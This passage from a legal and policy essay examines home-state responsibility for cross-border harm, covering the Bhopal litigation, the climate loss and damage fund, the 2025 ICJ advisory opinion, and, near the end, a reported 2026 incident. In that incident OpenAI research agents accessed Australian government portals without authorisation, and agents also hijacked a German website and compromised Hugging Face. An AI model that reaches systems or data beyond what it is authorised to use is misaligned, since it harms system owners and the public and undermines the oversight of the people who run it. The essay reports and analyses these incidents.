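### The American courts send the case to India

American lawyers filed the first suit within days. Eventually 145 actions, on behalf of about 200,000 people, came before one federal judge in New York, John Keenan. The Indian government, which had given itself the exclusive right to represent the victims, sued there too.

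Union Carbide asked Keenan to dismiss the cases under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case it has the power to hear because a foreign court is better placed to hear it. A judge applying the doctrine first asks whether the foreign court is adequate, then weighs the convenience of the parties and the interests of the two countries. The judge gives little weight to the foreign law being less favourable to the victims, unless it gives them no real remedy.

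India's government argued that its own courts were too slow and ill-equipped for the case. Keenan disagreed. Most of the witnesses and documents were in India, and Union Carbide accepted the jurisdiction of Indian courts. He also thought India had a much greater interest in the case than the United States, because its agencies had regulated the plant so closely that a list of the licences filled five pages. He concluded that keeping the case in New York would be "yet another example of imperialism".

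Keenan dismissed the cases in 1986 on three conditions. Union Carbide had to submit to the Indian courts and waive any time limit, agree to satisfy an Indian judgment that met minimal standards of due process, and disclose evidence under the broad American rules. The Second Circuit's *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India* (1987) upheld the dismissal and the first condition but struck out the other two. The appeal court thought New York law already allowed claimants to enforce foreign judgments, and that it was unfair to impose American disclosure rules on only one side.

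Neither court decided whether Union Carbide was liable. *Bhopal in the Federal Courts* (Krishnan, 2020) treats the litigation as a failure to give the victims justice. Amnesty International counts 16 later rulings on Bhopal claims by Keenan and the appeal court, all against the claimants.

### What the settlement came to

India then sued Union Carbide in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In February 1989, while the two sides were disputing an interim payment in the Supreme Court, they settled before trial for $470 million, about 14 per cent of the claim. Nobody consulted the victims. As in the Marshall Islands, the settlement ended the victims' claims before the extent of the harm was known.

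The settlement came to about $4,500 for each of the roughly 105,000 dead and injured people the court had assumed. Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow* gives an official total of 573,485 victims by October 2022, which reduces the figure to about $820. Actual payments depended on the injury, and the fund grew through interest and a stronger dollar. Broughton reports that families of the dead had received an average of $2,200 by late 2003.

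In 2010 the Indian government asked its Supreme Court to increase the settlement. The court refused in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/S. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023). It held that a settlement is either valid or must be set aside, for example because of fraud, and that no legal principle allowed a "top up". The government had not alleged fraud. Victims' groups argued that Union Carbide had fraudulently concealed how lasting the injuries would be, but the court was not persuaded.

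The Supreme Court also blamed the government. In 1991 the court had told the government to cover any shortfall and to insure at least 100,000 people who might fall ill later. The government never bought the insurance, and the court called this "gross negligence".

According to the Supreme Court of India, the money had been more than enough for everything except minor injuries. That conclusion depends on how officials classified the victims. Amnesty International reports that, because medical tests were incomplete, officials put many people in the wrong category or treated them as unaffected. If so, a surplus in the fund does not show that the victims were adequately compensated.

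### The dispute over extradition

Indian police arrested Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, on 7 December 1984 and released him on bail the same day after the American embassy intervened. He promised in the bail bond to return when summoned, but never did. The settlement had also ended the criminal case, but India's Supreme Court revived it in 1991. India repeatedly sought Anderson's extradition until he died in 2014. The United States rejected a formal request in 2004, saying that it did not meet the terms of the extradition treaty. Amnesty International accuses the American government of obstruction.

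In 2010 a Bhopal court convicted the subsidiary and seven Indians of causing death by negligence. They appealed, and by 2024 none of them had served a prison sentence. From 2005 onwards the court also issued seven summonses to Dow, the American chemical company that bought Union Carbide in 2001. The American Justice Department finally served one in May 2023, and Dow appeared that October to dispute the court's jurisdiction. Dow argues in its *Government of India Curative Petition* that it has no connection with a disaster that happened 16 years before it acquired Union Carbide.

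This complaint concerns the American government's own conduct, so it does not depend on attributing Union Carbide's acts to the government. Amnesty International notes that a treaty between the two countries requires each to use its best efforts to serve legal documents promptly. A delay of many years may well breach that duty. But the breach would have delayed a trial rather than caused the gas leak, so it would not make the United States liable for the deaths.

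### India's rule of absolute liability

A year after Bhopal, oleum gas escaped from a Delhi factory owned by the company Shriram. Ruling on the leak in *M.C. Mehta and Anr. Vs. Union of India & Ors* (1986, reported in 1987), India's Supreme Court adopted one of the strictest liability rules anywhere.

Under the nineteenth-century English rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a person who keeps something dangerous on their land is liable if it escapes and does damage, even if they were not at fault. The rule has exceptions for natural disasters, the acts of strangers, the victim's own fault or consent, and some activities authorised by statute. The Indian court removed all these exceptions for hazardous industry, which made liability absolute.

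The Supreme Court reasoned that society tolerates dangerous activity for private profit only on condition that the company pays for accidents. It said that only the company has the resources to discover and guard against the dangers, and that victims cannot be expected to work out which process failed. More unusually, the court held that larger and richer companies should pay more for the same harm, to deter them. It did not order Shriram to pay, but directed a legal aid board to bring the victims' claims in the ordinary courts. According to a case summary by InforMEA, a United Nations environmental law portal, the court relied on the rule again in a 1996 pollution case.

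This rule would have made India's claim over Bhopal much easier to prove but might have made a judgment harder to collect. The subsidiary's assets in India were worth only about one billion rupees, so India would have had to enforce any larger award in the United States. India's Supreme Court feared that American courts would find that a judgment based on absolute liability denied Union Carbide due process, and would refuse to enforce it.

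### The argument for a home-state duty

The moral argument that a home state has duties to people harmed by its companies abroad has four premises:

1. The home state can control the parent company, which can control the plant.
2. The home state profits from the plant.
3. The home state and the parent know about the danger, or could find out.
4. The victims have no adequate remedy elsewhere.

If all four are true, the home state should regulate its companies' foreign operations and let the victims sue in its courts. If it does neither, it should pay for the harm that results.

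The first premise holds if the United States could have regulated Union Carbide's foreign plants and Union Carbide could have intervened at Bhopal. The United States could clearly have required the company to run its foreign plants as safely as its American ones. For the second part, it is enough that the parent could have intervened, as a majority shareholder usually can. How much control Union Carbide actually had is disputed. A former manager of the Indian subsidiary swore that the parent insisted on storing the chemical in large quantities, against the manager's advice. Another former manager denied this and said that Indian engineers had done most of the detailed design and that the Indian government had restricted foreign involvement. Keenan did not resolve the conflict.

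Profit is a weaker basis for a home state's duty in this case. Union Carbide had the largest share of the business, but by 1984 the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity and the company was trying to sell it. Broughton reports that the Indian government held 22 per cent of the subsidiary, so if profit creates a duty, India had that duty too.

The parent company knew a good deal about the danger. American staff carried out three safety audits at Bhopal between 1979 and 1982, and managers in the United States received reports of a gas leak that killed a worker in 1981. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* describes striking differences in design and operation between Bhopal and the company's plant in West Virginia. There is less evidence of what the American government knew. Amnesty International reports that the State Department helped to promote the project, but a government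 can promote an investment without knowing whether the plant is safe. The premise is more convincing if home states have a duty to find out about such dangers, as source states do.

The fourth premise is partly true. The victims had a remedy in India, but the sums they received were small and mostly came late. Their real difficulty was that the parent, its assets and much of its internal evidence were in the United States. An American court could have removed that difficulty without the American government paying anything. On these facts, the argument strongly supports a duty to open the courts and gives some support to a duty to regulate. It supports payment by the United States only if better American regulation would have prevented the leak.

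### Sovereignty, double regulation and India's own fault

One objection to a home-state duty is that it would interfere with the country where the plant stands. Keenan wrote that India was entitled to weigh its need for pesticides against the danger, and that an American court should not impose American values on that decision. This is a good reason for the United States not to close a plant in India, but it hardly justifies refusing a trial that the Indian government had requested. Respect for India's sovereignty arguably required Keenan to take that request more seriously.

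Companies would also face two sets of rules, which might conflict. India wanted local engineers and equipment at Bhopal, whereas an American law might have required closer supervision by the parent company. Such conflicts are uncommon, since a company can usually satisfy both governments by following the stricter safety standard. Relying on the local government alone is also risky. Broughton recounts that DuPont, another American chemical company, obtained a clause in an investment agreement with India that freed it from all liability for accidents at a planned nylon plant.

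India's own failures are the most serious objection. Local officials knew of safety problems at Bhopal but hesitated to burden a struggling employer. The failures continued after the leak. Sharma (2026), in *Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, reports that a committee found 92 per cent of posts vacant in hospitals for gas victims. In the Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2026), a survivors' group complains that the state government has still not sought compensation from Dow or Union Carbide for contaminated soil and groundwater. These failures are a reason for India to bear part, perhaps most, of the cost, but they do not release the United States from whatever it owed, because the victims were not responsible for their government's negligence.

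### How far the law has moved

Present law gives home states some duties to regulate, but no general duty to pay. The Maastricht Principles, which a group of experts adopted in 2011, hold that a state must regulate companies that have their parent or main place of business there, to protect economic and social rights abroad. The principles are not a treaty. The United Nations committee that monitors the main treaty on those rights took a similar view in its General Comment 24 of 2017, which considers a state in breach if the state failed to take reasonable measures that could have prevented a foreseeable abuse by a company it could control. The committee also warned that *forum non conveniens* can deprive victims of a remedy. Its interpretations are influential but do not bind states, and the United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

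Courts have gone further against parent companies. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), some 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a British mining company and its Zambian subsidiary in England over pollution from a copper mine. The United Kingdom Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. It held that the parent might owe the villagers a duty of care if it had supervised or controlled how the mine operated, or had publicly claimed to do so, though owning the subsidiary was not enough by itself. The court thought Zambia would have been the natural place for the trial, except that the villagers could not have found the money or experienced lawyers they needed there. The companies settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

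In November 2025 the High Court in London held the mining company BHP liable for the collapse of a dam in Brazil ten years earlier. BHP owned half of the company that ran the dam. The judge applied Brazilian law, including its rule of strict liability for environmental damage. In the Bhopal case, an American court could in principle have likewise applied India's liability rule to a defendant whose assets it could reach.

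The European Union's due diligence directive of 2024 requires large companies to identify and prevent human rights and environmental harm in their own operations, their subsidiaries and parts of their supply chains. Amendments in early 2026 weakened it considerably. They raised the size thresholds for European companies from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, and removed the common European rule on civil liability, so whether victims can sue depends mostly on national law. The companies still covered have until July 2029 to comply.

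Governments have been negotiating a United Nations treaty on business and human rights since 2014, but it remains a proposal. A 2021 draft would have let victims sue where a company is based and barred courts there from using *forum non conveniens* to dismiss their cases. Even under that draft, compensation would have come mainly from the company rather than its home state.

### An AI model under licence

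Suppose a developer in state A trains a medical AI model and licenses it to a hospital chain in state B. The chain runs the model on its own servers to decide which patients need urgent care. The model misses the symptoms of a disease that is common in B, and forty patients die. As at Bhopal, the operator, the victims and the regulator are in the same country, while the designer is abroad.

The developer owns no part of the hospital chain, so it has less formal control than Union Carbide had. But its practical control may be greater if the licence lets it monitor, update or withdraw the model. It also knows more about the model than the hospital chain, which did not train it and may be unable to find its flaws. At Bhopal, by contrast, Indian engineers did much of the detailed design. The case for a duty on state A is strongest if the developer had discovered the problem and warned hospitals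 at home but not in state B. This would be a double standard like the one at Bhopal, and state A could prevent it by requiring developers to give foreign customers the same warnings.

Under current law, the families would probably first sue the hospital chain in B. They could also sue the developer in A, and a court following *Vedanta* would ask how far the developer had advised the chain or supervised its use of the model. The European directive would probably not help the families, because its rules on what happens after a sale mainly cover distribution, transport and storage, not how a customer uses the product.

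Under the reasoning in General Comment 24, state A should take reasonable steps to make the developer test the model for foreseeable uses abroad, and should give the families access to its courts. If state A did neither, and proper testing would have revealed the flaw, there is a reasonable moral case that it owes part of the compensation. If it did both, the developer and the hospital chain should pay, along with state B if its regulator approved the model carelessly.

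## Climate loss and damage

Loss and damage is the negotiators' term for harm from climate change that emission cuts and adaptation did not prevent, such as farmland lost to the sea. Unlike the gas at Bhopal, which came from one tank, greenhouse gases come from every country and mix in the atmosphere, so nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. Every country is both a source state and an affected state, though to very unequal degrees. Governments have argued for 35 years about whether the largest emitters owe compensation for loss and damage.

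### How an insurance pool became a voluntary fund

In 1991, during negotiations for the United Nations climate convention, Vanuatu proposed on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States that industrialised countries pay into an insurance pool to compensate low-lying countries for losses from rising seas. Half of each contribution would depend on the payer's national income and half on its carbon dioxide emissions. The islands adapted this formula from the Brussels Supplementary Convention on nuclear accidents, which used reactor capacity instead of emissions. The 1992 climate convention did not include the pool. Several island states, including Fiji, Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu, then declared that they did not give up any rights under the general law of state responsibility by joining the convention.

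The small islands won a separate article on loss and damage in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Article 8 recognises the importance of averting, minimising and addressing loss and damage, and encourages cooperation in areas such as early warning and insurance. In return, the United States and other rich countries obtained a sentence in the accompanying decision stating that article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". That sentence applies only to article 8. It does not exclude liability under other rules of international law, and the islands would hardly have accepted it if it had.

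Governments agreed in 2022 to create a loss and damage fund and decided in Dubai a year later how it would work. UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage* describes its mandate as helping particularly vulnerable developing countries respond to both sudden disasters and slow changes, including losses that have no market price. The Dubai decision "urges" developed countries to provide support and "encourages" others to do so voluntarily. It repeats that the arrangements do not involve liability or compensation. A country that applies does not have to prove who caused its losses or that anyone was careless, but it has no right to be paid.

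### What the fund has collected and paid

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledges from 27 contributors | $822 million |
| Pledges without a signed agreement, July 2026 | $196.61 million |
| Signed contributions not yet received, July 2026 | $128.25 million |
| Resources available to the fund, July 2026 | $474 million |
| Requests from developing countries | $2.8 billion |
| Payments to affected countries by late November 2026 | None |

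Most contributors to the loss and damage fund are developed countries. Climate Funds Update (2026) reports that they pledged about $661 million in Dubai but only about $144 million over the next two years, and that the first formal round of new contributions will start in 2027 at the earliest. The United States pledged $17.5 million in Dubai and left the fund's board in March 2025. *Loss & Damage Fund* (Palmuu, 2026) reports that the fund's co-chairs have warned that it could run out of capital by the end of 2027.

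The Loss and Damage Fund's start-up phase offers grants of $5 million to $20 million per request and reserves at least half the money for small island states and the least developed countries, according to a UNFCCC presentation. The board first set aside $250 million for this phase and added $92 million in July 2026. It had expected to consider its first four requests, from Jamaica, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Haiti, at the July meeting. The board postponed the first approvals until a meeting on 15–18 December (Hong, 2026, *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction over World Bank Role*). The World Bank, which holds the money as interim trustee, also disagrees with the board about which organisations meet its standards for receiving funds.

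On 26 August 2026 an avalanche of rock and ice set off floods in Nepal that killed more than 1,400 people. Nepal asked the UN climate disaster fund for $20 million, the most a country can request in one application. Carbon Brief's *Nepal's $20m 'loss-and-damage' claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026) compares this with the government's estimate of $2.7 billion in damage and economic losses, to which reconstruction would add another $4.8 billion. In October the fund's board held a special meeting and earmarked the money, the first it had set aside for a single country. Nepal still had to submit a proposal and had no firm date for payment. The New Indian Express' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million aid for Nepal* (2026) reports that the European Union's board member said the decision was "not a precedent" and that Pakistan's board member objected.

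The annual climate conference, held in Antalya in November, brought Nepal no further help (Bittle, 2026, *Nepal hoped for flood aid at COP31. It got nothing*). Developing countries wanted the text to call on developed countries for new and predictable grants. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) reports that the final version dropped even a general reference to the importance of adequate resources. Ibrahima Cheikh Diong, head of the loss and damage fund, told Pacific leaders that it had to move "from being ridiculous to being relevant" (PINA, 2026, *Global Loss and Damage Fund Chief assures Pacific of real financial action*). At the end of November, *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (SEJ, 2026) described disaster-hit countries as still waiting for support.

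Estimates of the total need are rough, but all are far above the pledges. Developing-country members of the board put economic damage alone at about $395 billion for 2025, according to Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap* (2025). All the pledges since 2023 would cover about 0.2 per cent of that year's damage. A widely used earlier estimate, by the economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino, was $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. The wide range reflects disagreement about future warming and how much damage adaptation could prevent.

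### The advisory opinion of July 2025

Vanuatu, prompted by a group of Pacific law students, led a campaign for an advisory opinion on climate change from the International Court of Justice. In March 2023 the General Assembly asked the court what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gas emissions, and what the legal consequences are if they cause significant harm. The court issued its opinion unanimously on 23 July 2025. The opinion is not binding and does not find any particular country in breach, but it is the most authoritative statement of the law on the subject.

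The court rejected the argument by some large emitters that the climate treaties contain all of a state's obligations on emissions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) singles out this point as crucial. The customary duty to prevent significant harm applies to the climate system alongside the treaties, so it binds even a state that has left the Paris Agreement. The court also found nothing in the treaties showing that governments meant to displace the general rules on responsibility and reparation.

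The duty is still one of due diligence, but the court called the standard "stringent" because the threat is so serious. A careful state has to do several things:

1. It must adopt and enforce rules capable of achieving deep, rapid and sustained cuts in emissions, for private as well as public emitters.
2. It must seek out and act on the best available science, and may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off precautions.
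3. It must assess the climate effects of planned activities, and notify and consult other states where appropriate.

The court expected more from states with greater means, as the International Law Commission had in its articles on prevention.

Most emissions come from companies and households, so attributing them to a state might have been a serious obstacle. The court avoided it by treating the state's own failure to regulate as the wrongful act. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* quotes the court's examples of conduct that may be wrongful: producing or consuming fossil fuels, granting exploration licences and providing subsidies. A state may also be responsible if it has not passed the laws needed to limit private emissions. The same reasoning applies to the uninspected chemical plant in case (b), but here it covers a whole economy.

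Causation is harder to establish. In *State Responsibility in Crisis*, Allinson (2026) observes that the law of state responsibility grew out of disputes in which one state injured another, whereas climate harm is cumulative, dispersed and spread over time. High emitters had argued that these features made it impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The court answered that a state can breach its duty whether or not anyone can trace a particular injury to it. It added that scientists can establish each state's total contribution to past and present emissions, and that an injured state may proceed against any state that has committed a breach without proceeding against all of them.

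To obtain reparation, an injured state must also show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its injury, which is the ordinary test. Under the court's two-part inquiry, a claimant must show first that climate change caused the event or trend, and then how far the resulting damage is due to a particular state or group of states. The court thought science could often establish the first and left the second to be decided case by case. It conceded that the causal link is more tenuous than for local pollution but denied that it is impossible to prove.

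A successful claimant can seek the usual forms of reparation. Restitution might mean rebuilding infrastructure or restoring an ecosystem. If the exact loss is uncertain, a court may exceptionally award a single overall sum within the range the evidence supports. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* notes that states owe the duty of prevention to the international community as a whole. An uninjured state may therefore demand that a breach stop, though it cannot claim compensation for itself.

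The opinion leaves open the two questions that matter most to a government drafting a claim: the date from which a careful state should have acted, and whether a state must pay only in proportion to its emissions or for a larger share of the loss. These omissions are understandable in an opinion given without a defendant, but the answers could raise or lower the amount owed by trillions of dollars.

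### What states and courts have done with it

Vanuatu drafted a General Assembly resolution in early 2026 to follow up on the opinion. An early version proposed an international register of climate damage, which would have recorded losses without deciding who owed what. The United States urged other governments to oppose the draft.

Courts have used the opinion more for prevention than for compensation. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights drew on it in a case about Norwegian oil exploration. The court held that a state must assess the emissions from burning the oil, including oil burned abroad, before approving production, but it found no violation by Norway. In January 2026 a Dutch court held that the Netherlands had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change. Neither court ordered a state to pay for damage in another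 country. A government seeking such an order still needs a defendant that has consented to a court's jurisdiction.

### Tracing losses to countries and companies

The second half of the court's causal test asks for something that climate scientists had already tried to calculate. Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin, then both at Dartmouth College, published a method in *National attribution of historical climate damages* (2022). It has four steps:

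1. They ran a simple climate model with all recorded emissions, then ran it again without one country's emissions. The difference is the amount of global warming due to that country.
2. They used the patterns in larger climate models to convert this difference into a temperature change in each other country.
3. They estimated from historical records how unusually warm years affect economic growth. Warmth tends to slow growth in hot countries and can raise it in cold ones.
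4. They applied that relationship to the actual temperatures and to the lower ones, and added up the difference in national income from 1990 to 2014.

"National attribution of historical climate damages" (Callahan and Mankin, 2022) estimates how much income the world lost because of each country's emissions. The calculation was repeated many times with different plausible values at each step to measure the uncertainty. Emissions from the United States and from China each cost the world more than $1.8 trillion in lost income between 1990 and 2014, and the five largest emitters together accounted for about $6 trillion. The losses fell mainly on warm, poor countries, while cooler countries such as Canada and Russia gained.

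In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), Callahan and Mankin applied the method to 111 large fossil fuel and cement producers. They counted emissions from the companies' own operations and from customers burning the fuel. They looked only at damage from extreme heat, measured by the five hottest days of each year in each region. They found that the world economy would have been $28 trillion better off between 1991 and 2020 without these companies' emissions. The likely range for losses attributable to Chevron, an American oil company, was $791 billion to $3.6 trillion.

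The top of that range is more than four times the bottom. The early steps are reasonably secure, because the physics is well understood and emission records are good. Most of the doubt comes from the third step, where economists dispute whether a hot year lowers income only for that year or reduces growth for years afterwards. The answer greatly changes the total. A different, much-cited study of climate and growth was retracted in December 2025 after critics showed that faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, had distorted its results. Both of Callahan and Mankin's studies omit deaths, lost cultures and most damage from rising seas, so their totals could be too low.

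A court would face two further problems even if it accepted every figure. Oil that Chevron sold and Americans burned counts towards the totals of both Chevron and the United States, but a victim cannot recover for it twice. The method also measures the effect of all of a country's emissions, whereas under the court's opinion the wrong is the failure to limit them with due care. If a state produced 10 per cent of the warming emissions, and proper regulation would have prevented a fifth of that state's emissions, its breach would account for only 2 per cent of the warming. If warming had caused the whole of Nepal's $2.7 billion loss, a strictly proportional award would then be $54 million instead of $270 million. Calculating that award would require an estimate of what a careful state would have emitted, which climate models cannot determine.

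### A Peruvian farmer against RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, a Peruvian city below a glacial lake. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, arguing that warming had melted the glacier, swollen the lake and put his house at risk of flooding. He estimated RWE's share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions at 0.47 per cent, later revised to 0.38, and asked the company to pay the same share of the cost of protecting the city. At the original figure, that share was about €17,000.

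A court in Essen dismissed the claim because it thought nobody could trace the danger to one emitter among so many. The appeal court in Hamm disagreed and ordered evidence to be gathered, and its judges and experts visited the lake in 2022. On 28 May 2025 the Hamm court accepted much of the claimant's legal argument. German nuisance law lets owners act against anyone who interferes with their property, and the court saw no reason to limit this to neighbours. It also held that the company's operating permits did not oblige a landowner in Peru to put up with the consequences, and that a large emitter could not escape liability merely because many others had contributed. If a real danger existed, RWE might have to help prevent it or pay a share of the cost proportionate to its emissions.

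The claim failed on the facts. The court's expert put the chance of a flood reaching the house in the next 30 years at about 1 per cent, and expected any floodwater that reached it to be too shallow and slow to endanger the building. The court therefore never heard evidence on whether warming had increased the danger or how much RWE had contributed. It allowed no further appeal.

The judgment answers the objection that liability for climate harm is impossible in principle, and lawyers for other claimants treat it as a breakthrough. But the judges' view of the law did not decide the outcome and does not bind courts elsewhere. The claim was against a company under national law, so the judgment does not show that Germany owed anything as RWE's home state. The next test may come in Switzerland, where a court in Zug agreed in December 2025 to hear a claim by four residents of the Indonesian island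 of Pari against the cement company Holcim. They want Holcim to pay 0.42 per cent of their losses, again based on the company's estimated share of emissions.

Paying by share departs from the rule in the Corfu Channel case, where Albania owed the whole loss although someone else had laid the mines. It is much fairer to a defendant that caused a small part of a global problem. But to recover fully, victims would have to bring hundreds of lawsuits, each for a small fraction of the damage. A fund paid for by the same emitters in the same proportions would make those lawsuits unnecessary. The islands had proposed roughly this in 1991.

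### Did voluntary funding replace liability?

One view is that rich countries offered a fund to avoid owing compensation, which makes the fund charity despite its name. Carbon Brief notes that the United States and others blocked steps that could have made them liable. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* argues that decades of climate talks drew attention away from the ordinary rules on cross-border harm, and that uncertainty about those rules strengthened the large emitters' position. It adds that the climate-related reparations most likely to be awarded today would go to fossil fuel investors, who can sue governments under investment treaties when new climate laws reduce the value of their assets. The campaign group Fill The Fund insists in its statement *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026) that the money should be reparations.

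The other view is that the loss and damage fund made liability easier to argue for. Governments accepted loss and damage as a separate kind of harm that calls for money, and applicants are now quantifying it. Nepal described its request as one for "financial compensation", regardless of the term used in the fund's rules. At board meetings, developing countries already describe contributions as a legal obligation. In July 2026 they persuaded the board to "urge" new contributions, over the objections of developed countries that preferred the word "encourage".

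The first view better explains the negotiations. The islands originally demanded liability, and after three decades they had a fund that nobody has to pay into. But the fund did not extinguish their claims. When Japan and the Marshall Islands settled with the United States over nuclear tests, they gave up further claims in return for the money. Countries that receive loss and damage grants sign no such release, and the International Court of Justice has confirmed in an opinion that the general law still applies. The General Assembly requested that opinion before the fund had any rules or money, so the fund did not prompt it. *Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* recounts that vulnerable states had turned to the courts out of frustration with the slow negotiations after the Paris Agreement. Contributors who wanted protection from lawsuits would have to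 offer far more than $822 million and ask for a waiver in exchange.

### What other industries can take from the climate cases

The duty to regulate extends most easily to other hazardous activities. The International Court of Justice derived it from the same customary rule it had applied to pulp mills and roads, and its reasoning does not depend on the chemistry of carbon dioxide. A government that licenses or subsidises another dangerous industry and leaves it largely unregulated cannot defend itself by saying that private firms did the damage. However, the stringent climate standard rests on decades of agreed scientific reports, and a state with a newer industry could more plausibly say that it did not yet know what to prevent.

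Dividing liability by each contributor's share of the harm can be applied only partly to other hazardous activities. The Hamm court and the opinion from The Hague both support the principle that a contributor to a common harm can be responsible even if its contribution was small. But shares are unusually easy to calculate for greenhouse gases. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, other gases can be converted into an equivalent number of tonnes, and governments and companies have kept records of fuel production for well over a century. Few other industries have a unit like this. Two pesticide plants of equal output may differ a hundredfold in the danger they pose, and so may two AI models trained with equal computing power.

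## Whether existing law makes states answerable for their AI developers

In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated a government's failure to regulate private emitters as the government's own wrong. A state harmed by a foreign AI system could make the same argument against the government of the developer's country. A June 2026 case, in which an American developer's models entered Australian government websites without permission, shows how far that argument extends under current law.

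### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was using an unreleased model to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the model tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It also read some of the portal's internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, or that it had deleted anything or kept its access.

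The models also reached the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). OpenAI thought the activity at the health institute looked like ordinary public access. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified Australia of a sixth government site by October.

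OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August but waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff found the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September.

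Some security specialists doubted that there had been a breach. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found archived copies of the portal's code which suggested that any visitor could have reached the files. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. But days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not authorised to". The tabled documents show that Services Australia had confirmed a vulnerability in the portal. The access was probably unauthorised, and the portal's weak security probably made it easier.

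It was one of several such incidents. *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem's post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, lists the others. In the spring, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. In July, OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, an American company that provides AI tools. Anthropic, another American developer, has reported four incidents of its own.

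### What Australia asked for, and from whom

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about its late disclosure. A parliamentary inquiry called Altman to appear, but he sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon called the breaches accidental and supported mandatory reporting.

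In September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) issued *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review that would examine whether Australia's existing offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several, including that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time and a new criminal offence for a developer that "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent harm by its model.

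Albanese also announced a new regulator that would enforce safety standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The legislation is due in 2027. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the company broke any Australian law.

Australia made these demands of OpenAI and its industry. The government's response, as reported, included no claim against the United States and no demand that OpenAI pay compensation. Van Benthem observed in early October that the incidents had involved companies and governments but not yet relations between states. Australia had little reason to turn them into a dispute between states, because the harm was small, the United States is its main ally, and, according to Pearlman, the government wants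 American AI companies to invest in the country.

### The claim Australia could have made

The source state would be the United States, where OpenAI has its headquarters, assuming that the company also ran the model there. If the servers were in a third country, that country might be the source state and the United States only the home state. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that it was acting on the American government's instructions, so Australia could not attribute the breach itself to the United States. It would have to complain about American supervision of the company. To win compensation it would need to establish seven things:

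1. The duty to prevent cross-border harm applies to harm done through computer networks.
2. The United States knew, or should have known, that developers' experiments endangered computer systems abroad.
3. It had the means to reduce that danger.
4. It did not do what a careful state would have done.
5. Australia suffered significant harm.
6. The American failure caused the harm.
7. Some court or tribunal has the power to decide the case.

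### The dispute over due diligence in cyberspace

Australia could make little use of the International Law Commission's articles on prevention, because they cover only harm through physical consequences. It would have to rely on the older customary rule from the Corfu Channel case, under which a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to injure foreign states. Governments disagree about whether that rule binds them in cyberspace.

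France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, Estonia and Finland are among the states that have said international law requires due diligence over cyber operations from a state's territory. The Dutch government wrote in 2019 that due diligence is an obligation in its own right and that a state which violates it may commit an internationally wrongful act. The United States told the United Nations in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and sense of legal duty needed to make due diligence a general obligation. The United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. The sceptics can point to a 2015 report in which a group of government experts at the United Nations recommended, as a voluntary norm, that states not knowingly allow cyber operations from their territory that violate international law. Governments would have had little need to recommend this if they had thought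 it was already law.

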